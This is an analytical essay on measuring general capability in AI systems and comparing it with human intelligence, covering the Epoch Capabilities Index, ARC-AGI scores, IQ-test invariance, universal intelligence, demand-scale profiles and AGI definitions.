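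Ho and colleagues say that one number can't capture everything a model can do, and that they chose to use one for simplicity. It still predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions had an average R² of 0.81, meaning they accounted for about 81 percent of the variance in scores. Some of the errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images.

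### Why reversals do not fit on a line

Every slope in the index is positive, so a test-taker with a higher C than another also has a higher expected score on every benchmark. The difficulties and slopes affect how large the lead is, but not who leads. This would still be true if Epoch replaced the logistic curve with any other curve that always rises.

People and models can be placed on a single scale only if whoever leads on one test leads on all of them, apart from luck. Suppose a person scores 90 percent on a puzzle test and 10 percent on a science test, and a model does the opposite. The closest fit matches one of the tests perfectly and gives the other a slope of zero, so the second test has no effect on where the person and the model are placed.

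Comparisons between people and models have produced reversals nearly as stark as this. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, skilled generalists score 22 percent, slightly below what guessing among the four options would give. Experts in the field score 81.2 percent and the best model 94.6 percent. The ARC-AGI tests, which require finding the hidden rule behind a few visual examples, used to give the opposite result. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private version of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 percent. On its successor, ARC-AGI-2, ordinary people averaged 60 percent, while OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Models had already been ahead of people on science tests since 2023.

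The leading models have since closed this gap. According to ARC Prize, which runs the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 by November 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 matched GPT-6.2 on the first test and came within two points of it on the second. Weaker models still fall far short. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, listed in October, scored 22.7 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

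Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. This test consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 in May 2026. GPT-6 reached 99.95 percent in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent in November.

Most people do not do well on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played the games in San Francisco, with one attempt at each. ARC Prize describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, by which it means that at least two people finished each one. In the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. The models' percentages instead measure how few actions a model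 needs compared with the median player who completed each level. GPT-6 was also ahead by that measure, using fewer actions than the median player on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 scored 62.7 percent under ARC Prize's standard conditions, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 percent with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. Faisal (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-6.2 in *ARC Prize 2026*, from 70.3 to 100 percent, and says that Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard conditions with 81.2 percent. Preserving the reasoning seems fairer for comparisons with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, but the standard conditions are better for comparing companies' models on equal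 terms. The formula has only one C for each model, so whoever compiles the scores has to choose which conditions to use.

A model that beats a person on every test will rank above that person on any scale where a higher score on each test raises the overall position, whichever tests are included. Cases where a model beats a person on some tests but loses on others should therefore become less of an obstacle to a shared scale as AI improves, but models would have to stop losing on all kinds of tests, not just visual puzzles.

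### Nine levels of human ability beside the models

A study published in September 2026 added people to the data in nine tiers, from the average human up to committees of domain experts. The first version used a single line, like the ECI, and left out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including the ARC-AGI tests. The resulting chart showed models passing one human tier after another, but only because the researchers had removed the tests that would not have fit this pattern.

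In the second version, they kept all the benchmarks and gave each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a positive loading λ on each ability, and f is the score that guessing would earn:

expected score = f + (1 − f) × σ(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − D)

This means a person can outscore a model on one test and trail it on another. Suppose the person has an ability of 2 for puzzles and −1 for science, and the model has −1 and 2. On a test that draws only on puzzle ability, with a difficulty of 0 and no guessing, the person should score 88 percent and the model 27 percent. On a similar science test, the scores swap. Because the abilities are added together, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The researchers also tried multiplying them, much as Kovacs and Conway do in process overlap theory, but the estimates did not converge.

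They named the four axes after the benchmarks that define them:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | The best models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | Above the average human, near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous chemistry and biology | Probably above every human tier |
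| Agentic Capabilities | Long software tasks, freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | Below people, but nobody had run these tests on recent models |

The researchers estimated a probability of 0.85 to 0.95 that models had passed each human tier on the science axis. They think this mostly reflects how much the models can recall. That is a good explanation for the chemistry test, because no chemist has read the whole field. People with doctorates in chemistry scored 43 percent on it, and the best model scored 81 percent. The explanation is less convincing for mathematics, given the proofs that models found in 2026.

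The data were sparse, with scores for only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and an average of about six scores per test-taker. Ordinary people had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans, while experts had mostly taken hard ones. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. The researchers then required experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and committees to be at least as good as their members, but this still left two competing solutions. All ten runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers also assumed that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last.

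The assumption about model families is mild, because the data can override it. The assumption about experts is stronger, because it doesn't allow a chemist to be worse at visual puzzles than other capable people. Few experts had taken the puzzle tests, so the finding that experts still lead the models on Fluid Intelligence rests partly on this assumption. Even so, four axes clearly describe the data better than one. They were better at predicting scores held out of the analysis, by about 30 times the margin of error.

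Six of the ten runs reached the solution shown in the table. The other four placed the human tiers lower on Agentic Capabilities and higher on Fluid Intelligence. In that solution, models were about to overtake everyone at agentic work but had not yet caught up with the average human at puzzles. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The ARC-AGI-2 results favor the majority solution, because GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5 percent in July, far above the public's average of 60 percent, though the Fluid Intelligence axis also depends on other tests.

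The researchers extended the recent trend and expected models to match domain experts on Fluid Intelligence by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. On September 2, a day after the date their charts treat as the present, ARC Prize listed a score of 99.95 percent for GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-3. The previous best was 30 percent, so models will probably reach both levels sooner than the researchers expected.

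### What sets the distance between two ratings

Extra axes help get the order right, but they don't show how far apart two test-takers are. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Lewis argues that the distances come from the logistic curve, which Epoch chose by convention, just as the spacing of IQ scores comes from the bell curve. Other curves can fit benchmark data just as well.

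Suppose three models score 50, 73 and 88 percent on the same benchmark. The curve determines whether the first step was larger than the second:

| Curve | First step ÷ second step |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.0 |
| Straight line | 1.5 |
| S-curve with a longer lower tail (complementary log-log) | 1.3 |
| S-curve with a longer upper tail (log-log) | 0.9 |

All four curves put the models in the same order, but progress looks steady on the logistic curve and seems to slow down on the third.

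Lewis regards the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem by itself. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a different curve would change the overall results little. The larger problem is that benchmarks change along with the models. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at separating similar models, the scores could keep rising at the same rate. The formula can separate these two changes only under the assumption that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data can be used to rank the models but not to measure how far apart they are.

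The ECI appears to show AI progress speeding up in 2024, a well-known result that may come partly from the tests themselves. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in two other measures, though Lewis suspects both have the same flaw.

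A different measure of the same models gives very different distances between them. The evaluation organization METR reports a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take humans. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the same update would be worth 6 or 7 points.

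A researcher could get true units by using only benchmarks with equal slopes, but those units would measure success at answering benchmark questions. If one person gets 60 percent on a mathematics test and another gets 40 percent, the first has 2.25 times the second's odds of answering a question correctly, but that doesn't mean the first is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

Rankings are more robust. If one model beats another on a reasonable test, it is probably better at whatever the test measures, whichever curve is correct. That is enough to conclude that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4. Rankings don't help much in comparing people with models, because their order can depend on the test. Lewis thinks a single scale works within each group because human brains resemble one another, as do language models. He thinks the human and AI scales correlate poorly with each other.

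### IQ tests for language models

Researchers have given models tests designed for people. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) used the Wechsler adult scale. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) used parts of it to test early and current models, and clinical psychologists scored the answers against human norms.

Both teams had to make choices that don't arise when testing people. IQ norms depend on age, so the 2024 researchers had to pick an age group for the models and chose 25 to 29. The 2026 researchers rewrote the questions as text and image prompts and left out the processing-speed subtests, which would have been hard to interpret anyway because, as Lewis points out, a model answers faster when it has more computing power.

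*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) also compared models with people, using a test of understanding emotions. GPT-4 scored 117 on an IQ-like scale, higher than 89 percent of the human participants, and a smaller model called Koala scored 83. Some models couldn't complete the test. For others, the researchers tried additional prompts and used the best result, to see what the models could do under ideal conditions.

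To interpret such a score as we would a person's, we need measurement invariance, the condition that failed when researchers compared different generations of people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formal definition:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the test score, w is the trait the test should measure, v is the group the test-taker belongs to, and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that once we know someone's level on the trait, knowing their group does not help us predict their score. In Spearman's model, a test would need the same loading and the same starting level in both groups to meet this condition.

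Interpreting a model's vocabulary score by human norms could overestimate its general ability. Among people, vocabulary has a loading of about 0.8 on g. Suppose the loading is the same for models, but training on a vast amount of text raises their scores by two standard deviations at every level of the underlying ability. A model with average ability would then get the equivalent of an IQ of 130 on the vocabulary test. A psychologist who saw that score from a person would estimate their g at 1.6 standard deviations above the mean (0.8 × 2), an IQ of 124, but the model's ability is equivalent to an IQ of 100.

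A test's loading on the general factor can also differ between people and AI systems. A person who repeats a list of digits has to hold them in mind, while a language model still has the list in its input. If every model gets full marks, the test can't measure differences between them, even though it separates people quite well.

*Position* (2025) argues against treating AI systems' scores on psychological or educational tests as equivalent to people's without first checking for invariance. Researchers can check this by fitting the same measurement model to a sample of people and a sample of AI systems and comparing the results. If the results differ, the test may be unsuitable for AI, the trait may work differently in AI systems, or they may not have the trait at all.

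Most checks so far of whether a test measures the same property in people and models have used personality questionnaires, which failed badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in people. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, concludes from such studies that the same questionnaire does not measure the same property in people and models.

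This evidence doesn't transfer directly to IQ tests, because questions with right answers leave less room for this kind of distortion. Agreeing with everything can't help anyone define a word, for example. The evidence from ability tests is thinner but points to the same conclusion. The review reports that reasoning models such as o3 can match human accuracy while frequently relying on shortcuts that the test designers did not intend. Models' scores on Raven's matrices are also only weakly linked to their scores on standard benchmarks, which is a further hint.

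Scores can still be accurate without invariance. GPT-4 did outscore 89 percent of the human participants on the test of understanding emotions. But a person's IQ also lets us predict how they will do on tasks we haven't tested, because researchers have measured those correlations in people. To make the same predictions from a model's IQ, we would need to measure the correlations in models.

### Uneven profiles in late 2026

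Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows how much a model's standing can vary from one kind of task to another:

| Test | Score | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 93.8% | The public averages 60% |
| ARC-AGI-3, preserving hidden reasoning | 97.7% | 100% matches the median successful player on every level |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | 81.2% | Same as above |
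| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | Share of projects done at least as well as by a professional |

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5 percent of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports Fable 5.2's score on the index, along with scores of about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Both are within about a point of Fable 5.2 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra is slightly ahead of it, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to which of these models does the best freelance work.

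If we assume that professional freelancers are about as good at visual puzzles as other people, the model beats them at the puzzles but usually loses to them at their own work. A single scale can't represent this reversal. However, the freelance index compares one model with a different professional on each project. A web designer who had to do everyone else's projects as well might score much lower than 41 percent.

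In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, describes trying Fable 5.2 on a range of tasks before its release. Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks someone can do with a computer, and calls the model "almost" there. It turned a small keyboard into a game console on the first try, without public instructions, and wrote six games for it. It also produced a business plan that would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had submitted it after a semester's work. Mollick stopped that experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business.

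The model's weaknesses were in taste and judgment. Mollick asked it for a fun, engaging version of a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Checks found no major errors in the model's research, but its first version was a dull website for a fifteen-week course, with tests, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not noticed any of them itself. Mollick is unsure whether the cause was the model, the instructions or a difference in taste.

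These are one user's impressions, and no human expert attempted the same tasks for comparison, but they suggest a limit to indexes built from benchmark scores. A benchmark with fixed answers can check whether a model's statements about Auden are correct, but it does not penalize the model for failing to recognize that the course is boring.

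## Measuring the generality of a single system

Claude Fable 5.2 does much better on some kinds of task than on others, but a general factor can't measure how general the model is, because it describes a group of test-takers. The factor also depends on which other test-takers are in the group. If a developer released fifty copies of a program that solved hard puzzles and failed easy ones, adding them all to the sample could change the factor so much that the ordinary programs looked unusual.

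Several researchers have tried to measure the generality of one person or program directly. They all have to decide in advance which tasks count and how to combine the results, and these decisions can affect the answer as much as the system does.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed counting every task that a computer could set. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be a game, an exam or anything else that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The total reward in any environment is at most 1. An agent π then has a universal intelligence of

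Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

Some weighting is necessary because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose simplicity because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. IQ tests often rely on it too. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

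Legg and Hutter's measure ranks specialized systems low. Deep Blue played superb chess, but chess is a single, fairly complex environment, so it gets little weight, and Deep Blue would score almost nothing anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program would do slightly better than chance in a huge number of environments.

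Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random environments, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, warn that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

The other main objection is that program length depends on the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in one game and 0.1 in another, and agent B does the opposite. If the first game takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 6, A scores 0.114 on the two games and B scores 0.027. On a machine that reverses the lengths, B wins by the same margin. Switching machines changes a program's length by a limited number of bits at most, but ten bits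 change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they concede that they have no elegant solution.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports emphasizing performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters because the simplest environments supply most of the score. People may have no great advantage in these environments, since much of the human brain is specialized for processing sensory input. Legg and Hutter even wonder whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms. A measure that left this in doubt would be a poor guide to how well a system could do human work, though Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not favor humans.

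### Capability and generality

Universal intelligence is a single total, so it can't distinguish an agent that does fairly well everywhere from one that does brilliantly in a few heavily weighted environments. A study published in 2021 separated the two by measuring capability and generality independently. It starts from a curve showing the share of tasks that an agent solves at each level of difficulty:

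- capability = the area under the curve
- spread = √(capability × (2H − capability)), where H is the average difficulty of the agent's successes
- generality = 1 ÷ spread

If an agent solves everything up to some limit and nothing beyond it, its average success is exactly half as difficult as the limit. Then 2H equals its capability and the spread is zero. Failures on easy tasks combined with successes on hard ones increase H and therefore the spread. These three agents have the same capability:

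| What the agent solves | Capability | H | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half of everything up to difficulty 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Nothing up to difficulty 4, then everything up to 8 | 4 | 6 | 5.7 | 0.18 |

The first agent is easy to predict, because if it can solve a task, it can solve every easier one. Even a weak program would have infinite generality if it solved every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder. The researchers also used a version of generality that runs from −1 to 1, to compare tests with different difficulty scales. If 8 is the highest difficulty, the three agents score 1, 0 and −1.

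They applied the measures to existing and new data on people, animals and machines:

- **Mazes.** On this scale, 496 people averaged 0.31. About 13 percent were below zero, meaning that they tended to fail the easier mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3 percent of the variance, yet some individuals were very general.
- **Letter series.** The 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved many difficult series, but they were less general than most of the people because they missed simple series of other kinds.
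- **Recognizing distorted pictures.** People were both the most capable and the most general, ahead of monkeys and six neural networks. People and monkeys were reliably good at the easiest pictures, and none of the networks were.
- **Remembering smells.** Ten rats had to tell a new smell from up to 71 earlier ones. Their success hardly depended on how many smells they had to remember, so their generality was low.

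The maze result is the most useful here because it shows that people can be general on a test where the population has no dominant factor. The researchers also found little sign of the pattern that Spearman's law of diminishing returns might suggest, in which more capable agents are less general. However, they redefined the law in terms of their own measure, so this finding doesn't settle the dispute about correlations between tests.

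In one of the study's comparisons, based on simple environments with rewards, the machines were more general than people. The language models of late 2026 are very different from the systems in the study, so its rankings of people and machines are out of date.

This method's results depend heavily on the difficulty scale. The researchers tested 419 programs that classify iris flowers by the size of their petals and sepals. When they rated a flower's difficulty by how many similar flowers belonged to other species, the most general program was a kind of decision tree. When they instead rated it by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between groups.

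A difficulty scale can also hide a gap in an agent's abilities. A program might answer every verbal question correctly but no picture questions. If half the questions at every level have pictures, the program solves half the questions at each level, like the second agent in the table. But if the scale rates every picture question as harder than every verbal one, the program solves every question up to some difficulty and none above it, so it looks perfectly general. This could easily happen if researchers based difficulty on how often programs fail.

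### Eighteen demand scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) rates each question on 18 scales rather than a single difficulty scale, which would treat a hard logic puzzle and an obscure history question as the same kind of challenge. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, both of which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, a question with ten easy sums requires no more mathematical ability than a question with one, but someone who gets each sum right 95 percent of the time will get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

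Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B" and similar statements might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. The researchers had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, after checking that its ratings agreed with people's. They then tested 15 language models and plotted each model's success against the demand on each scale, which gave every model a profile of 18 abilities. A model's profile doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, unlike its rating on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

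Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its strong third ability doesn't make up for that. An average of the four abilities wouldn't show which one was too low.

In the profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Working through a problem step by step improved reasoning and, more surprisingly, the understanding of other minds. The ADeLe Team, which developed the scales, also used the ratings to predict which questions each model would get right. It measured accuracy by how often a question the model got right had been given a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50 percent. The team reports that its predictions averaged 82 percent across the 15 models on new questions from familiar tasks, and 80 percent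 on unfamiliar tasks. The small drop is impressive because benchmark averages are of little use for predicting performance on unfamiliar tasks.

The ratings also cast doubt on the benchmarks. The team checked whether 14 of them measured the abilities their designers claimed and no others. The best scored 40 percent and nine scored zero. Some of these failures may reflect the team's strict standard, but the results suggest that a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures.

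The choice of scales and the wording of their levels determine what a profile can show. The ADeLe Team replies that the initial list matters little as long as researchers test which scales predict performance. That is a good answer for forecasting but a less convincing one for generality, because how even a model's profile looks depends partly on what counts as level 4 on each scale. The scales also can't reveal a weakness in an ability that none of them covers, such as hearing, which the researchers left out of the first version because they designed it for language models.

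The study, published in *Nature* in 2026, still uses version 1.0 of the scales. The strongest models in it are from the generation of OpenAI's o1. The team says much more powerful models and agents have appeared since, and has invited other researchers to help develop new versions of the scales.

### Scoring AI against human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent:

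| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A score of 100 percent requires mastery of all ten areas, which many college graduates would not reach, so GPT-5's total of 57 percent doesn't mean it was 57 percent as intelligent as a person. In August 2026, the project's page still listed only these two models, so the table doesn't cover current ones.

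A taxonomy of human abilities may not suit machines. Zhou and colleagues argue that working memory and processing speed, for example, are not very informative about AI systems. Because the taxonomy comes from factor analysis, it can also miss tasks that nearly all adults do equally well but a machine might fail, such as recognizing a chair. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by adding tasks such as recognizing everyday objects.

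The choice of abilities has a modest effect on the total. Dropping hearing, working memory and speed, and weighting the other seven abilities equally, raises GPT-5's score from 57 to 63 percent and GPT-4's from 27 to 31 percent.

How the scores are averaged matters much more. With a simple average, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should count as generally intelligent at all. Hendrycks and colleagues share this concern and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores, because a system could score 90 percent and still have a form of amnesia.

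*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) uses stricter averages that penalize an uneven profile. GPT-5's score falls from 58 percent (the figure in the first version of the definition) to 24, and GPT-4's falls from 27 to 7. One of these averages is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of a full score. With the scores in the table, that gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15 percent. Replacing the zero with 1 percent instead raises the result to 39 percent, even though nobody could tell a score of 1 percent from zero in practice.

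Fourati is right that a serious weakness can limit everything else a system does, but the size of the penalty is largely arbitrary. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30 percent of the full mark would add only 3 points to its simple average but would increase its geometric mean from 15 to 54 percent. Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the strict score of 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average across ten abilities have different units.

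Researchers also have to decide whether workarounds count. A model that can't form long-term memories can reread a whole project's files each time it starts work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides the weakness, and argue that it takes a lot of computing power and breaks down on tasks that last weeks. Someone who cares only about results could reply that people also rely on notes. The answer depends on whether researchers want to know if a system resembles a human mind or if it can do a human's work.

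### Skill and the ability to acquire it

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the Cattell–Horn–Carroll definition with fixing its ten areas in advance, which prevents developers from picking the ones where their system does well. It also notes that the definition does not require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. A system could therefore earn many of its points through practice.

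In 2019, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks are from the old. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to solve 90 percent of the puzzles in a new game, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled at the game, but the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

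Applying the definition to a language model requires deciding whether its training counts as experience. If it does, the model is very inefficient compared with a child, who learns to talk from far fewer words. If training is more like evolution, which gave the child a brain ready to learn language, only what happens afterward counts as experience, and a model that picks up a new rule from three examples looks very efficient. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and the same model could be less efficient than a person under the first and more efficient under the second.

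Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, agree that skill is not enough but object that learning is only one of many human abilities. In one test, people judge which of two lines is longer after seeing them for a fraction of a second. The task requires almost no learning or knowledge, yet people who need less time tend to do better on complex mental tests (a correlation of about 0.5). Gignac and Szodorai instead define intelligence as the maximum capacity to achieve *novel* goals. Their definition also differs from Legg and Hutter's, which doesn't require the goals to be new.

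Practice can make a test a poor measure of a person's general ability. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits. After about 250 hours of practice, one student could repeat 68 digits and another 82, and one of them later reached 106. In other research, practice with digits did not improve memory for letters. A psychologist who didn't know about the practice would have badly overestimated these students' general ability. Simply repeating a test can also raise scores. When people took a 36-question version of Raven's matrices three times, they got about two more questions right each time. Other studies suggest that such gains come from familiarity and better test-taking strategies, not better reasoning.

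AI developers often train programs on test questions, which a psychologist would never do with a person before measuring their intelligence. This was the normal procedure for programs that solve Raven-style puzzles, and according to a review cited by Gignac and Szodorai, the 60 questions in the standard test were too few for training. Language models can also encounter test questions by accident in their training data.

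Gignac and Szodorai propose defining artificial *general* intelligence as the common factor in the scores of a population of AI systems, to match the meaning of general intelligence in psychology. Under this definition, no single system could be an artificial general intelligence, however many things it could do.

In 2024 they concluded that AI systems had mostly shown achievement and expertise, not intelligence. The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to describe that way. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude can't have helped find one by remembering the answer. The evidence from puzzles is less clear, because developers could have trained their models on many similar puzzles.

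Researchers who test a system on new problems must decide how new the problems have to be. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, which is enough to pass a lenient test. A stricter test might require methods unlike anything in the training data, but most human mathematicians would fail an equivalent test, since they usually solve new problems by combining methods they have learned.

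## What a general factor would and would not imply for AI development

Some people use g to predict what AI will become, and others cite the lack of a single factor as evidence of what AI can never be. Most of these arguments need an extra premise that does not follow from g.

### g as a guide for engineers

In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, Serpico and Frixione (2018) argue that the relevance of g to AI development depends on what engineers want. They are replying to the argument that g shows intelligence to be a single thing, so a machine could have it too, and engineers should look for the mechanism behind it. Engineers who only want a machine that behaves as flexibly as a person, whatever goes on inside it, could use IQ tests to help evaluate it. Others want to copy the processes that make people intelligent, which would require g to be a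 real mechanism in the brain. Serpico and Frixione doubt that it is, and they warn that building one general-purpose mechanism may be the wrong strategy.

Their doubts about the brain have held up, since nobody has found a mechanism that accounts for most of g. Their alternative, building many special-purpose systems that would produce general intelligence by interacting, has done less well. The most general systems of 2026 are language models, which get much of their breadth from learning to predict text.

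In a more careful version of the argument, g is only evidence that people have a general learning capacity. Yudkowsky accepts this much, but the evidence is weak because animals that learn a much narrower range of things, such as mice, also have a general factor. Suppose 95 percent of species with a general learning capacity would show a general factor, and 80 percent of species without one would too. Someone who thought a species was 50 percent likely to have the capacity should raise that estimate only to 54 percent after learning that it has a general factor. The range of things people can learn is much better evidence that a general mind is possible, though it doesn't show engineers how to build one.

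### Blue cars, red cars and Go

Another common inference is that capabilities arrive together, so a system that is strong in science will soon be strong in persuasion or planning. Yudkowsky compares wanting a safe AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things to wanting one that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving either color involves nearly the same work, so a designer would have to add something to stop the AI from driving red cars, and that addition might fail.

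He also describes the opposite mistake, in which an imaginary person thinks even tic-tac-toe requires an AI that can do anything a human can. Some people seriously predicted this about Go, and AlphaGo proved them wrong.

Whether two capabilities appear together depends on which two they are. For example, people disagree about whether an AI could be a superhuman engineer and still understand people badly. Experiments that train a model on one skill and test it on others can help answer this, though correlations between benchmarks can't settle it.

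### What training in mathematics does to other skills

Several groups ran experiments of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Most used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts thousands of problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared this with teaching a model to reproduce another model's worked solutions. They started from the same model each time and used only mathematics problems:

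| Test | Before training | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13% | 52% | 56% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 43% | 56% | 58% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 30% | 22% | 41% |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 38% | 35% | 40% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69% | 42% | 70% |

Mathematics training improved the model's programming under one method and worsened it under the other. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics, and in most of them the gains had not carried over to other areas.

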